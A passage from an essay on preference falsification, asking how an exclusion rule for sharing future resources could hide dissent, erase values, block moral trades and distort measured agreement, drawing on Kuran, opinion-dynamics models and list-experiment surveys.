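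If eligibility stays conditional forever, the silence can last much longer. While enforcement has limits, the silence could break at any time and reveal that an agreement with seemingly near-unanimous consent had 70% all along. Contracts that nobody can break would prevent such sudden collapses, because automatic expulsion would apply to the thirtieth dissenter as surely as to the first. But they would also remove the main way hidden dissent has come to light in the past.

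### The surprise of 1989

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of communism so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Governments that most people privately despised seemed invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition was bound to grow explosively. The authorities had better information than the public, but they kept it secret. Kuran notes that every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

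Eastern Europe fits a pattern that Kuran had already found elsewhere, in which revolutions surprised even people with excellent sources and strong reasons to predict them correctly. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. The Shah's exiled opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately doubted that the monarchy would fall, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin predicted in Switzerland, a few weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, that his own generation would die before the revolution came. Historians easily found causes afterwards, because a revolution brings hidden grievances into the open and makes the outcome look inevitable.

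Kuran concludes that such surprises will continue. He defended this claim at length in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) and applied it to the Arab uprisings in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (2011). There he argued that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from stating their political preferences openly. Observers can sometimes tell that a society is vulnerable, but to predict when it will erupt, they would have to know everybody's threshold. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein says that people probably don't know even their own. Some Iranians who joined the revolution were amazed to find themselves there, because they hadn't known that they needed only four others to go first.

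This claim makes the theory a little too hard to disprove. If silence is compatible with both contentment and fury, neither a quiet decade nor a sudden revolt can count against the theory. Anyone who used it to argue that a particular agreement was full of hidden dissent would face the same problem. The theory gives a reason to distrust apparent consent under an exclusion rule but can't establish that the consent is false.

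In *The Authoritarian Wager*, Slantchev and Matush (2016) argue that the unrest of 1989 was less surprising than the governments' response to it. By the mid-1980s, specialists had noticed falling consumption and worsening social conditions in the Soviet bloc and were forecasting unrest. People had taken to the streets before, in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981, and each time the protests were ended by force. Almost nobody expected that in 1989 the governments would not defend themselves the way China's had a few months earlier.

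Slantchev and Matush object that cascade models leave out the state. A cascade begins with a handful of people, whom the state can easily disperse. Soviet troops still fired on protesters in Lithuania when ordered to, and police in East Germany and Czechoslovakia still broke up demonstrations on orders. Slantchev and Matush also reject the possible defense that Kuran's model explains only why people protest and leaves the outcome to others, because people in the model join on the assumption that larger crowds are more likely to win. If the government can crush a large crowd as easily as a small one, they lose that reason to join.

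In their own model, a ruler chooses whether to use repression. His supporters are content with things as they are and tend to stay at home, trusting the police to deal with trouble. If he isn't strong enough to deter everyone, he may do better by calling off the police, so that his supporters feel threatened and come out to defend him. This is a gamble. He survives if the opposition turns out to be half-hearted, falls peacefully if he has overestimated his support, and faces a damaging conflict if both sides are committed.

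This objection seems right about how the revolutions ended. Kuran's thresholds can't explain why a government with loyal troops would keep them in barracks. But Slantchev and Matush's ruler gambles partly because he doesn't know what his citizens want, so their account needs hidden preferences too. Applied to an exclusion rule, their argument implies that the outcome depends mainly on the enforcers. The example above relied mostly on the assumption that twenty open dissenters would make expulsion impossible, but a determined panel could expel them anyway. Their model also suggests that rule-makers might suspend a rule to find out whether the groups that quietly benefit from it would argue for it.

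### Models of what people say and what they think

Historical cases are few, and nobody can rerun them, so researchers have turned to simulations. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tests Kuran's theory with a computer model in which many simulated people follow simple rules. With some refinements, the theory can account for cascades that are rare but sweeping. The result depends on how much people know about the whole system, not just the people around them.

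In Helbing's simulations, people under a government that controls information tightly know exactly what they mustn't say but have little idea what their neighbours think. Small acts of dissent are rare and people learn a lot from each one, so resistance spreads faster and further when it does start. Where limits are blurry, people test them more often and learn more about each other, so protest is more frequent but smaller. Helbing also compared 2,226 country-years of autocratic rule and found about 2% more protests per head for each additional point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy. This supports only the claim about frequency, and the index alone accounts for about 5% of the variation. The claim about speed and size comes from the simulations.

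A precise exclusion rule resembles the tightly controlled society. The forbidden list makes the limits clear, but it doesn't show how many other groups are hiding their values to stay just within them. *An Agent Based Model of Centralized Institutions* suggests a further reason for caution when one institution controls many rewards. Someone who breaks a religious rule in Iran may expect to suffer both in the afterlife and in his career, so he has several reasons to falsify his preferences. Such societies are prone to cascades if people also want to conform to each other. An exclusion rule that takes away both a group's share and its vote similarly combines penalties.

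In *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice*, Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues (2026) let private opinions change as well as expressed ones. Each simulated person has one of each, and each opinion is either for or against. At every step, the program picks a person and updates one of his two opinions. When it updates the expressed opinion, the person sometimes ignores others and says what he thinks. Otherwise he looks at a few randomly chosen neighbours. If he has been speaking honestly, he gives in only when all of them publicly disagree with him. If he has been hiding his opinion, he expresses it when at least one of them does.

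The effect of this rule depends heavily on how visible dissent is. Suppose people consult three neighbours and 10% of the population dissents openly. Leaving independence aside, a hidden dissenter finds at least one open ally 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), while an open dissenter faces three opponents, and falls silent, 73% of the time. If 20% dissent openly, the figures are 49% and 51%. So even when one ally is enough, about 20% of the population must dissent openly before a hidden dissenter is as likely to speak up as an open one is to fall silent.

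In one version of the paper's model, a person who has been feigning a view comes to believe it when all the neighbours he consults express it. How often people revise their private opinions, compared with their public ones, then affects the point at which general agreement breaks down, and sometimes whether it breaks down gradually or abruptly. In the other version, a person can be privately won over by his neighbours while publicly saying the opposite, and the relative frequency of private and public revisions makes little difference. When each person has few connections, the population can also show hysteresis, meaning its present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. If something similar held for groups under an exclusion rule, repealing the rule would not necessarily bring back the earlier opinions.

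None of these models includes an institution that hands out galaxies, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Slee (2012) warns in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that researchers who build a network into a theory of protest can't then treat the importance of networks as a finding. Likewise, a model that assumes one ally is enough can't count that as a finding. The simulations are most useful for showing that a few plausible habits can produce long silences and sudden breaks without anyone intending either.

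### When pretence becomes belief

Kuran's threshold model holds private preferences fixed while public ones change. This simplification is reasonable over a few years but fails over generations, because children form their beliefs partly from what adults say.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran argues that hidden objections tend to disappear. *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a Living Economics teaching page about the theory, describes how ideas that are "unthinkable" because decent people condemn anyone who voices them can eventually become "unthought". As people stop voicing objections, they become less aware of the official view's disadvantages and more aware of its advantages. Someone who has never heard the objection that caste violates equality may never think of it.

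Caste is Kuran's main historical case. Under the Hindu doctrine of karma, a person's rank at birth reflects his conduct in earlier lives, so a low rank is deserved. Villagers who doubted this had good reason to keep quiet, since their own caste could ostracise them. A child there would hear the doctrine from believers and from people pretending to believe, and could not tell them apart. After enough generations, few people would have doubts to hide. This explains how a system that disadvantaged so many people could last so long with little open resistance. The explanation is hard to check, however, because villagers who kept their doubts secret left few records of them, and some may have passed those doubts on in private.

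Kuran finds a milder version among critics of communism. Some dissidents risked prison to say that the party lied and that officials lived in luxury. But many of them wanted a better socialism and did not think seriously about doing without it, because other people's silence still partly shaped their thinking.

In Kuran's account of 1989, hidden opposition to communism suddenly came into the open, which may seem to conflict with the idea that decades of pretence turn into sincere belief. One possible explanation is that people could check official claims about daily life against what they saw in the shops, but had little experience against which to test claims about how a market economy would work. They could still dislike the government while losing their ideas about what should replace it. Another is that communist rule in Eastern Europe lasted only about forty years, and many people could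 remember what came before it. A hidden value that people can't check against experience, such as a belief about what wrongdoers deserve, seems more likely to be forgotten, as the alternatives to socialism were.

Forethought's essay, by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, gives an example closer to an exclusion rule. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century, and the US federal government put the church under intense pressure to end it, including loss of the vote. The Idaho Territory required voters to swear that they did not belong to any organisation that taught polygamy, which disqualified even Mormons with one wife or none. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, in the essay's words, "conveniently experienced divine revelation" that the church should prohibit plural marriage. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy.

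The essay uses this case to show that outward conformity can become actual belief. The case does show that a religious community can sincerely reject something it once considered sacred, but it is less clear how this happened, because a group's values can change without any member changing their mind. Some members may have persuaded themselves of the new doctrine. Others died, and their children grew up without polygamous households around them. The church also gained millions of converts who had never believed in plural marriage, while some of the people who cared most about it broke away and formed groups that still practise it.

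Even a very faithful community loses values over a long enough period. Suppose thirty groups hide a value and each has a fixed chance of passing it on to the next generation, with generations of 25 years. (These numbers are again invented.)

| Chance of passing the value on | Groups left after 300 years | Groups left after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 95% | 16 | 0 |
| 99% | 27 | fewer than 1 |

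Three hundred years is at the short end of Ord's guess for how long the long reflection would last, and 10,000 years is one of MacAskill's figures. Over 10,000 years, even a 1% chance of failure per generation would probably eliminate every hidden value on the list. Much longer lifespans would slow this loss, and written records would let later people rediscover a value that nobody held any more. Kant's defence of retribution, for example, will presumably still be in the archives. But people won't look for arguments for a forgotten view unless they already take it seriously.

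If the rule-makers lifted the rule after ten years, all thirty groups might come forward. If they lifted it after 300 years, and each generation of a group had an 80% chance of passing on its hidden values, only two groups would have anything to reveal because the rest would have forgotten. The rule-makers might then take the lack of response as proof that the rule had never silenced anybody.

### Faiths that survived in hiding

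Some communities have kept forbidden beliefs for much longer than the forgetting argument would suggest. Japan's rulers banned Christianity in 1614 and forced suspected believers to trample on holy images. In 1865 a group of villagers told a French priest in Nagasaki that they shared his faith. Their families had baptised their children and recited prayers in secret for about 250 years, without priests. In the Portuguese town of Belmonte, descendants of Jews whom the king had forcibly converted in 1497 were still saying Jewish prayers at home when an outsider, Samuel Schwarz, found them in 1917. French Protestants also worshipped in secret after 1685.

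People in these communities had places where they could say what they believed. A family in Belmonte misrepresented its beliefs to the neighbours but spoke honestly at home, so the children heard both versions and knew which was real. The forgetting Kuran describes happens only if people keep up the pretence at home. If parents lie to their children too, perhaps because a child can't be trusted with a dangerous secret, the belief may disappear within one generation.

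They also had rituals to perform. Baptism, fasting and fixed prayers can preserve a belief through a generation that understands it poorly, and performing them together reassures everyone that others still believe. The Mormon case differs because the practice was plural marriage itself, which is hard to hide from neighbours while raising children. When the church gave up plural marriage, it lost much of what would have kept the belief alive.

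A public denial also seems more likely to become sincere when a group's own leaders explain it as a correction than when everyone in the group understands it as a lie told to outsiders. Woodruff led the church and presented the change as the will of God, so Mormons who obeyed him did not have to think of themselves as hiding anything. The Japanese villagers had no comparable authority of their own telling them that Christianity was false.

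The religious community that believes in retribution has temples, schools and a long tradition of sermons, so it might keep its belief for centuries if inspectors stayed out of its homes. A few thousand scattered people who reached the same belief by reading philosophy would have no private institution to teach it, so their belief would probably vanish first, even if their arguments for it were better. Concealment would favour values supported by strong communities and rituals, whatever the merits of those values.

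A belief can also change while it is kept secret. After 250 years without priests or books, the Japanese Christians' prayers contained Latin and Portuguese words that nobody understood. Some communities declined to join the Catholic Church even when it became legal, because the religion passed down to them had come to differ somewhat from the one the missionaries taught. A value that reappears after being hidden for a long time may therefore be a poor guide to what its original holders would have said.

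### Progress or loss

Forethought gives other examples of beliefs that changed after outside pressure. Some countries abolished slavery because Britain pushed them to, and democratic values spread in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Few people would want those changes undone. Forethought also lists religious conversion by conquest, where it is much harder to say that the winning view was better. A value's disappearance under pressure is therefore little evidence of whether people were right to abandon it.

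Suppose a hundred groups write "no" to the question about suffering every year for three centuries, though thirty of them privately disagree at first. In one version of this history, those thirty hear the best arguments on both sides, change their minds within a generation, and are sincere from then on. In another, they never hear an argument against their view, but they keep quiet about it, so their children never learn what they thought and write "no" sincerely out of ignorance. Both versions produce the same register of declarations and, by the end, the same private beliefs. A perfect lie detector would find every group honest in the final year. To tell the two histories apart, someone would have to know how the beliefs had changed and what people had been free to say at the time.

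The descendants can't settle the matter by asking whether the world has improved, because they would judge by the values that won. Forethought argues more generally that people's approval of modern values is weak evidence of moral progress, because those values shaped the people judging. It uses total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, as an illustration. If the US fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, most of whom would presumably be glad to exist. On that view, the shift to small families was arguably an enormous loss. Hardly anyone sees it as one, and that would be true whether total utilitarians are wrong about population or everyone else has stopped considering the question.

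## What declared values no longer reveal

The register of declarations is ambiguous from the day the agreement starts. Suppose thirty of the hundred groups have values beyond the limit of 0.7 and declare exactly 0.7 to get in. The register would be the same if those thirty groups sincerely held 0.7, so reading it gives an observer no reason to favour either explanation. If she thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that many groups would hide their values, she should still think so afterwards.

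She may find it suspicious that thirty groups declare 0.7, the most extreme value the rule allows. Tax economists look for a similar cluster when they count people who report incomes just below a threshold. She would see no cluster if the form allowed only "yes" and "no". To work out how many groups are hiding more extreme values, she needs to know how many would have declared 0.7 without the rule. Perhaps a large bloc already held that position, and the drafters set the limit there so that the bloc could join. Even if she gets the number right, she won't know which groups are hiding or how much, because groups at 0.71 and 0.99 both declare 0.7.

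### What would tell the two worlds apart

If groups have to declare their values over and over, their inconsistencies may give them away. Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues (2021), in *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure*, model a population in which each person has a fixed private opinion, either 0 or 1, and declares one of the two at every step. Everybody hears everybody else. A person's odds of telling the truth are roughly

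γ × (past declarations that match his private opinion) / (past declarations that contradict it).

The number γ measures honesty. If γ is 3, someone who has heard both opinions equally often is three times as likely to tell the truth as to lie. Everyone has the same γ, and the observer knows what it is.

Let D be the long-run share of declarations in favour of an opinion. As long as neither side has a large majority, the share of people who privately hold that opinion is

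[D(γ − 1) + 1] / (γ + 1).

Suppose that thirty of a hundred groups hold a minority view and γ is 3. In the long run only 10% of declarations express the view, but the formula gives the true share, (0.1 × 2 + 1) / 4 = 0.3. The observer can also identify the thirty groups, because each expresses the view about 25% of the time and each of the others only about 4% of the time.

The method breaks down when the minority is smaller than 1/(γ + 1), which is 25% here. Its members then hear so little support that they end up lying almost always, and the observer learns only that the majority is at least 75%. If γ were 2 instead of 3, the cutoff would be a third, and the same thirty groups would go undetected. The observer also needs the right value of γ. If 10% of declarations express the view, she will estimate the minority at 37% if she wrongly assumes that γ is 2, and at 23% if she assumes it is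 5. A single poll is not enough either, since Jadbabaie and colleagues show that even a late poll can show the wrong side ahead.

*Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure* (Tang, Adler et al., 2023) drops some of these assumptions. People can have any pattern of connections, and their resistance to pressure can differ by amounts the observer doesn't know. The observer compares each person's declarations with the ones that person has heard. A group that says "no" 95% of the time probably leans towards "yes" if its acquaintances have said "no" 98% of the time. With a long enough history, this comparison recovers everyone's private opinion, even when public opinion approaches complete agreement.

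The observer must wait much longer if open disagreement dies out. When disagreement persists, making the chance of error ten times smaller adds a fixed amount of waiting. When it dies out, the same improvement multiplies the waiting time under the worst-case bound. The result also depends on everybody continuing to voice the unpopular opinion now and then. In the model, the chance of this at step t never falls faster than in proportion to 1/t. If a group's chance of a candid answer in year t were exactly 1/t, the group would give about six candid answers in 300 years and ten in 10,000 years, and the answers would keep coming. If the chance were 1/t², the group would give fewer than two on average, however long the observer waited. Tang and colleagues note that her estimates could then be unreliable.

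An exclusion rule looks more like the second case, or worse. A group could lose its share by giving one candid answer, so groups hiding their values would be very careful not to. If groups are asked only once, there is no history of answers at all. Both papers also assume that private opinions never change, which is doubtful over centuries.

A private channel would be more useful than public declarations. In 1982 Tom Bradley, the black mayor of Los Angeles, led the polls for governor of California and narrowly lost. Some commentators blamed voters who had told pollsters what sounded acceptable, though this explanation is disputed. *Rationalizing systematic discrepancies between election outcomes and opinion polls* (Gamberi, Vivo and colleagues, 2022) models how such gaps arise. In the model, each voter casts a secret vote and may also declare a preference in public. Voters want their declarations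 to match both their real opinions and what others declare, and other people's declarations can change their real opinions. The model uses historical election data to help estimate the true vote behind a new set of declarations.

Past secret ballots show how far people's public answers differed from their private ones. The parties to a new agreement would have no earlier ballots to learn from, so they would have to hold some. Survey researchers also use list experiments, which hide each person's answer inside a total. A secret ballot could reveal that thirty groups want to legalise retributive punishment without revealing which thirty. That would correct a false impression of unanimity, but groups still wouldn't know whom to trade with.

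### Agreement that looks wider than it is

Forethought's 2025 essay discusses whether most people with power would eventually reach the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. One hopeful argument is that humanity may already be close to moral agreement, because people with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

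The essay replies that people have strong practical reasons to conform in both their behavior and their stated beliefs. Someone who expresses very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to cooperate or trade with others. Coercion or ideological conflict also becomes more likely when one group's stated morals differ greatly from another's. People have these reasons whatever they privately think, so one would expect much stated agreement even among people who would disagree if it were safe to. Outward conformity also tends to change what people eventually believe, as it did with Mormon polygamy, so even sincere agreement may not mean that people reached the same answer independently. Present agreement is therefore weak evidence that people would converge if they could think and speak freely.

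This removes a reason to expect convergence but doesn't show that people would diverge. The essay's other grounds for doubt don't depend on anyone hiding their values. Health and wealth are useful for almost every purpose, so people who agree about them now may disagree once they have plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values could move further apart as they do more. Two people who start walking from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

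Governments are a good example of agreement under pressure. Forethought points out that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. Anyone who counted the governments that praise democracy would greatly overestimate how many want it, though the pretence does show that democracy has prestige. Declarations of acceptable values would likewise show which values the rule rewards, without showing how many people hold them.

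An exclusion rule adds a formal reward to the ordinary pressures to declare acceptable values, so agreement among the admitted groups is even weaker evidence of what they actually value. The agreement may also be temporary. Groups need one another's approval while they hope for a share of the stars, but they may stop caring about it once they own distant galaxies that they can't lose.

An observer who knows that people are rewarded for giving a particular answer can only partly correct for the reward. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) shows why with a model of cases like the Dreyfus affair, in which the French public applauded the real spy while an innocent officer took the blame. People take turns saying which of two accounts, H or L, is true. Each person has some private evidence and can see all the earlier answers. A correct answer earns 1, and saying L earns a bonus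 of v whether or not L is true. A person therefore says H only if she is at least (1 + v)/2 sure of it. With a bonus of 0.25, she has to be 62.5% sure, so some of the people who say L think H is more likely. This makes an answer of L weaker evidence for L and an answer of H stronger evidence for H.

Eventually everyone gives the same answer, because the earlier answers outweigh any one person's evidence. Everybody knows about the bonus and correctly allows for it, but it still makes a consensus on L less reliable. In one example, the two accounts start out equally likely and no single piece of private evidence can more than triple the odds. If H is true, raising the bonus from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of a consensus on L from 25% to 50%. The chance that a consensus on L is right falls from 75% to 64%.

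Gradwohl and colleagues prove that this happens whenever strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence. Otherwise, a bigger bonus can help. In their counterexample, most people have strong evidence, and with a bonus of 3/7, everyone else says L if the first person does. With a bonus of 7/13, an opening answer of L no longer makes everyone else say L, because it might have come from someone with moderate evidence for H. People use their own evidence for longer, and the chance of a consensus on L when H is true falls from 16.3% to 15.6%. But if the bonus rises to 3/4, that chance exceeds 35%.

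The model assumes that the bonus is smaller than the value of being right. If it were larger, everyone would say L and nobody would learn anything from the answers. A group could easily value a share of the stars more than being right.

### How a rule seems to confirm itself

After a few years, the rule-makers will want to know whether they excluded the right values. If few groups object, and those that do are appalling, the rule-makers will probably conclude that they did.

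In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury explains why the objectors look so bad. In a south Florida enclave where everybody hates Castro, someone who suggests studying whether to normalise relations with Cuba is in effect announcing that he doesn't care about his standing there. People who do care keep quiet, even if they hate Castro and merely think the question worth studying. Loury compares this to Gresham's law, under which people hoard good money and spend bad money until only the bad is in circulation. Moderates likewise keep their opinions to themselves, so the public debate on abortion, for example, can become more polarised than the population.

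The enclave's suspicion therefore becomes more accurate over time. At first, many of the people who raise the subject of Cuba may be loyal members with an honest question. Once those members stop raising it, most of the people who still do don't share the enclave's values. In his 2026 lecture, Loury adds that silence then signals caution instead of agreement, and that public speech reflects how risky each belief is to express and no longer how many people hold it.

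In the hundred-group example with the smaller prize, the rule-makers would be right about the ten extremists they can see. But they would be mistaken to judge the rule by those ten, because the twenty hidden groups are the hardest to justify excluding. With the larger prize, they would see no objectors and might decide that a stricter limit would do no harm.

People can miss moral decline for a similar reason. Forethought observes that it is often taboo to point out ways the world has become morally worse by some standard, because that means defending a view that is now unacceptable. Losses are therefore harder to talk about than successes, which makes the record of progress look better than it is.

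A rule whose few visible objectors are all appalling may still be a good one, since a rule that excluded only groups who enjoy torture would look the same. To tell a good rule from one that silences reasonable objectors, the rule-makers need other evidence, such as what groups said before they heard about the rule, or what they say where nobody penalises them for it. An open "yes" on the form is also worth taking seriously, because a group that loses its share by giving that answer has little reason to fake it.

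### Trades that nobody proposes

Ord compares moral trade to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. The swap makes both happier. But if one is embarrassed by what he likes and praises his own sandwich instead, they will probably each eat what they brought.

In an invented example, groups A and B each own five star systems near Earth and five distant ones. A values each near system at 3 and each distant one at 1. B's values are reversed because its religion teaches that believers should live far from everyone else. The forbidden list includes this doctrine, and declaring a preference for distant systems would reveal that B holds it, so B declares the same values as A.

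| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to B by its declared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two near systems for two distant ones | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| All five for all five | 30 | 30 | 10 |

If B were honest, A would take all the near systems and B all the distant ones, and each would have 30 instead of 20. But their declared values are identical, so they appear to have nothing to trade. A well-meaning broker would advise B against the full swap, since it appears to halve the value of what B owns. A has told no lies and nobody objects to its values, but it also loses 10 and will never find out.

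B may also have to make bad trades to keep up the pretence. Suppose a third group, C, values all systems at 2 and offers B one near system for two distant ones. By its declared values, B would gain 3 and give up 2, so it should want the trade. By its real values, it would gain 1 and give up 6. If B keeps refusing offers like this, people may start to doubt its declared values.

Forethought expects groups to go on valuing different locations even in a technologically advanced society, so such trades could be common. It also suggests that groups with similar concerns may have less to offer each other. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no single act of worship serves both. Either of them could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Groups with forbidden values may be some of the best trading partners for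 everyone else because they want such different things, but when they copy the majority's values, they seem to have the least to offer. The losses would be smaller if most groups wanted as many resources as possible for their own very specific purposes, since Forethought thinks such groups would gain little from trade anyway.

B could try to get around the problem by pretending to want distant systems for astronomy. A would have no reason to care whether this was true, because A gains 2 from every one-for-one swap whatever B does with the systems it receives. Ordinary buyers often use such pretexts. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. The sellers want his money and don't need to know his motives, so he could claim to be buying for a museum. Even if B had to use one of its ten distant systems for telescopes to make the story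 convincing, it would still have 27, which is much better than 20.

The pretext preserves most of the gains in this example. It works because distant systems have innocent uses, the other side doesn't need to know the real reason, and the pretext is easy to keep up. But it also has to justify how much is traded. A modest interest in astronomy might justify swapping two systems but not all five. If they swapped only two, A and B would each end up with 24.

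A pretext also becomes less believable as more groups use it. Suppose twenty groups really want distant systems for astronomy. If B is the only group using astronomy as a cover, there is about a 5% chance that a group giving this reason is hiding its real aim. If thirty groups use it as a cover, the chance is 60%, and real astronomers may become reluctant to ask for distant systems.

Some trades can't be made under a pretext, because the hidden value is what the parties are bargaining over. Ord's vegetarian could offer her friend a deal only because she knew that he cared about poverty. The religious community that believes in retribution might gladly promise never to vote to lift the ban on retributive punishment, in exchange for a few more galaxies. Groups that find such punishment horrifying might think this a good deal, since they fear the community's vote. But the community can't offer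 the promise without admitting that it would otherwise want to lift the ban, and it would then lose the share it already has. Hostile groups would also learn what to threaten. The community therefore stays silent and keeps its vote, and the other groups never learn that they could have traded galaxies for a promise not to use it against the ban.

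## Measured evidence of how much people hide

The number of missing trades and how misleading the register is both depend on how many groups hide their values. The earlier examples used invented figures. Nobody has studied groups dividing up galaxies, but researchers have measured how much individuals hide their opinions from pollsters, officials and classmates. The results range from almost no hiding to a great deal, depending on the topic and the audience.

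### Hiding an answer inside a total

Researchers usually measure hidden beliefs with a list experiment. Suppose they want to know how many of 2,000 people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. They split them randomly into two halves. Each person in the first half reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports only how many are true. People in the second half do the same with a fifth statement added, "I think wrongdoers deserve to suffer". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.3, so about 30% of people hold the belief. If only 20% admit to it when asked directly, then about 10% of people, or a third of those who hold the belief, are hiding it.

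*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a survey of 1,927 people that the political scientist Eric Kramon conducted in Kenya after the 2007 elections. People who heard four ordinary statements about the campaign said that 1.73 of them were true on average. The average was 1.93 when the list also included "You received money from a party or politician", and 1.96 when it instead included a statement that such money had decided their vote. This suggests that about 20% had taken money and about 23% had let it decide their vote. Only people who took money could have been swayed by it, so the second figure must be higher by chance. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted taking money, but clearly fewer admitted that it had swayed them.

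The biggest weakness of list experiments is random error. Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and responses to the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people has a typical standard error of 4.1 percentage points, against 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

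If a hundred groups gave one answer each, the same formula implies a standard error of about 18 points, so a true figure of 30% could easily come out as 10% or 50%. The list would usually be more accurate than a direct question only if more than about 18 of the groups lied when asked directly. Polling each group's members would provide more answers, but the groups would have to let pollsters in.

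People must also answer the list honestly. Someone for whom all five statements are true gives himself away by saying "five", so he may say "four". *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) notes that researchers also assume everyone who misreports does so in the same direction. Suppose 10% of people hide a belief in retribution, while another 10%, who live among believers, falsely profess it. The errors in their direct answers cancel out, so a list experiment would find no bias even though a fifth of the population is lying. An exclusion rule mostly pushes groups to hide such a belief, but a leader who has to satisfy both the panel and a devout congregation faces pressure in both directions.

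Longer lists may also lead people to undercount, as a study of Vladimir Putin's popularity suggests. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments from early 2015 to estimate his support at about 80%, within 10 points of what Russians said when asked directly. A 10-point gap could still mean a lot of hiding. If 90% of people said they supported Putin and only 80% did, half of the people who didn't support him were lying.

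The gap between Putin's two figures could also mean that almost no one was hiding their view. According to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, the researchers ran the same kind of experiment on Fidel Castro, about whom Russians have little reason to lie. Asked directly, 60% said they supported him, but the list estimate was nine points lower. If the list method lowered Putin's figure by as much, that could account for nearly the whole gap.

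*Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2022), a later memo by the same team, addresses the problem. In experiments the team ran between late 2020 and mid-2022, Putin appeared 10 to 20 points less popular than in polls. But tests on uncontroversial subjects again produced estimates that were too low, and the researchers tentatively concluded that he was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The data therefore can't show whether a large share of his opponents hid their views or hardly any did.

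### Thirty years of list experiments

Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment up to the end of 2017, published or not. They compared the results with answers to direct questions in 264 cases where researchers had expected people to misreport. The table shows the average gap for several topics. A positive gap means more people claimed something when asked directly than the list experiment implied, and a negative gap means fewer did.

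| Topic | Experiments | Expected gap | Average gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | Positive | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | Negative | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | Negative | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | 10 | Positive | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | Negative | +4 | −2 to +9 |
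| Religious prejudice | 12 | Negative | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice against gays and lesbians | 16 | Negative | −1 | −8 to +6 |

Misreporting was usually below 10 percentage points, and for prejudice it was close to zero, which surprised Blair and colleagues. These results are evidence against the assumption that people routinely lie about disreputable opinions. Perhaps some people don't think of their prejudices as disreputable, or don't care what an interviewer thinks.

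Blair and colleagues argue that a sensitive question produces a biased answer only when four conditions hold. The person must have an audience in mind, think it could learn or guess the answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving another one. A citizen of a dictatorship can easily meet all four conditions, and the average gap was largest for support for dictatorships. A group filling in the form would also meet all four.

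The averages also understate how often people with something to hide will hide it, because they include people with nothing to hide. The gap for a concealed view equals the share of people who hold it multiplied by the share of those holders who lie. If a fifth of voters sold their votes, an 8-point gap would mean that two in five sellers denied it. In the first version of the hundred-group example, the 20 groups that hid their values produced a 20-point gap, but they made up two thirds of the groups outside the boundary.

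Many of the experiments were too small to be conclusive. In 98 of the 264, a direct question would probably have been more accurate. According to the paper's *Errata*, with 1,000 people, misreporting has to exceed 5.6 percentage points before a list experiment is the better choice. Blair and colleagues therefore think the cautious reading is that average gaps of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics, while smaller ones remain possible. Several scholars also told them that they had "not found anything" with a list experiment and never published it, so the published results may overstate how much people hide.

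Undercounting like that seen with Castro could also distort the averages, making people seem to exaggerate popular views more than they do and conceal unpopular ones less than they do. Across all topics, the average gap was 12 points where researchers expected exaggeration and only 3.5 where they expected concealment. If every list estimate were about 4 points too low, correcting them would bring both gaps to roughly 8 points. It would also remove the odd result for racial prejudice, where people seemed to confess to more of it than they had. But 160 of the 166 experiments that Blair and colleagues could check passed a statistical test for faults of this general kind, although the test may miss small ones.

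### When officials might be listening

A sudden political shock during an ordinary survey can reveal that people are hiding their views. On 25 September 2006, Chinese state television announced that Chen Liangyu, the popular Communist Party chief of Shanghai, had lost his post and was under investigation for corruption. Foreign media mostly described this as a power struggle. A national survey happened to be under way, and its interviewers spoke to 119 people in Shanghai before the news and 281 afterwards.

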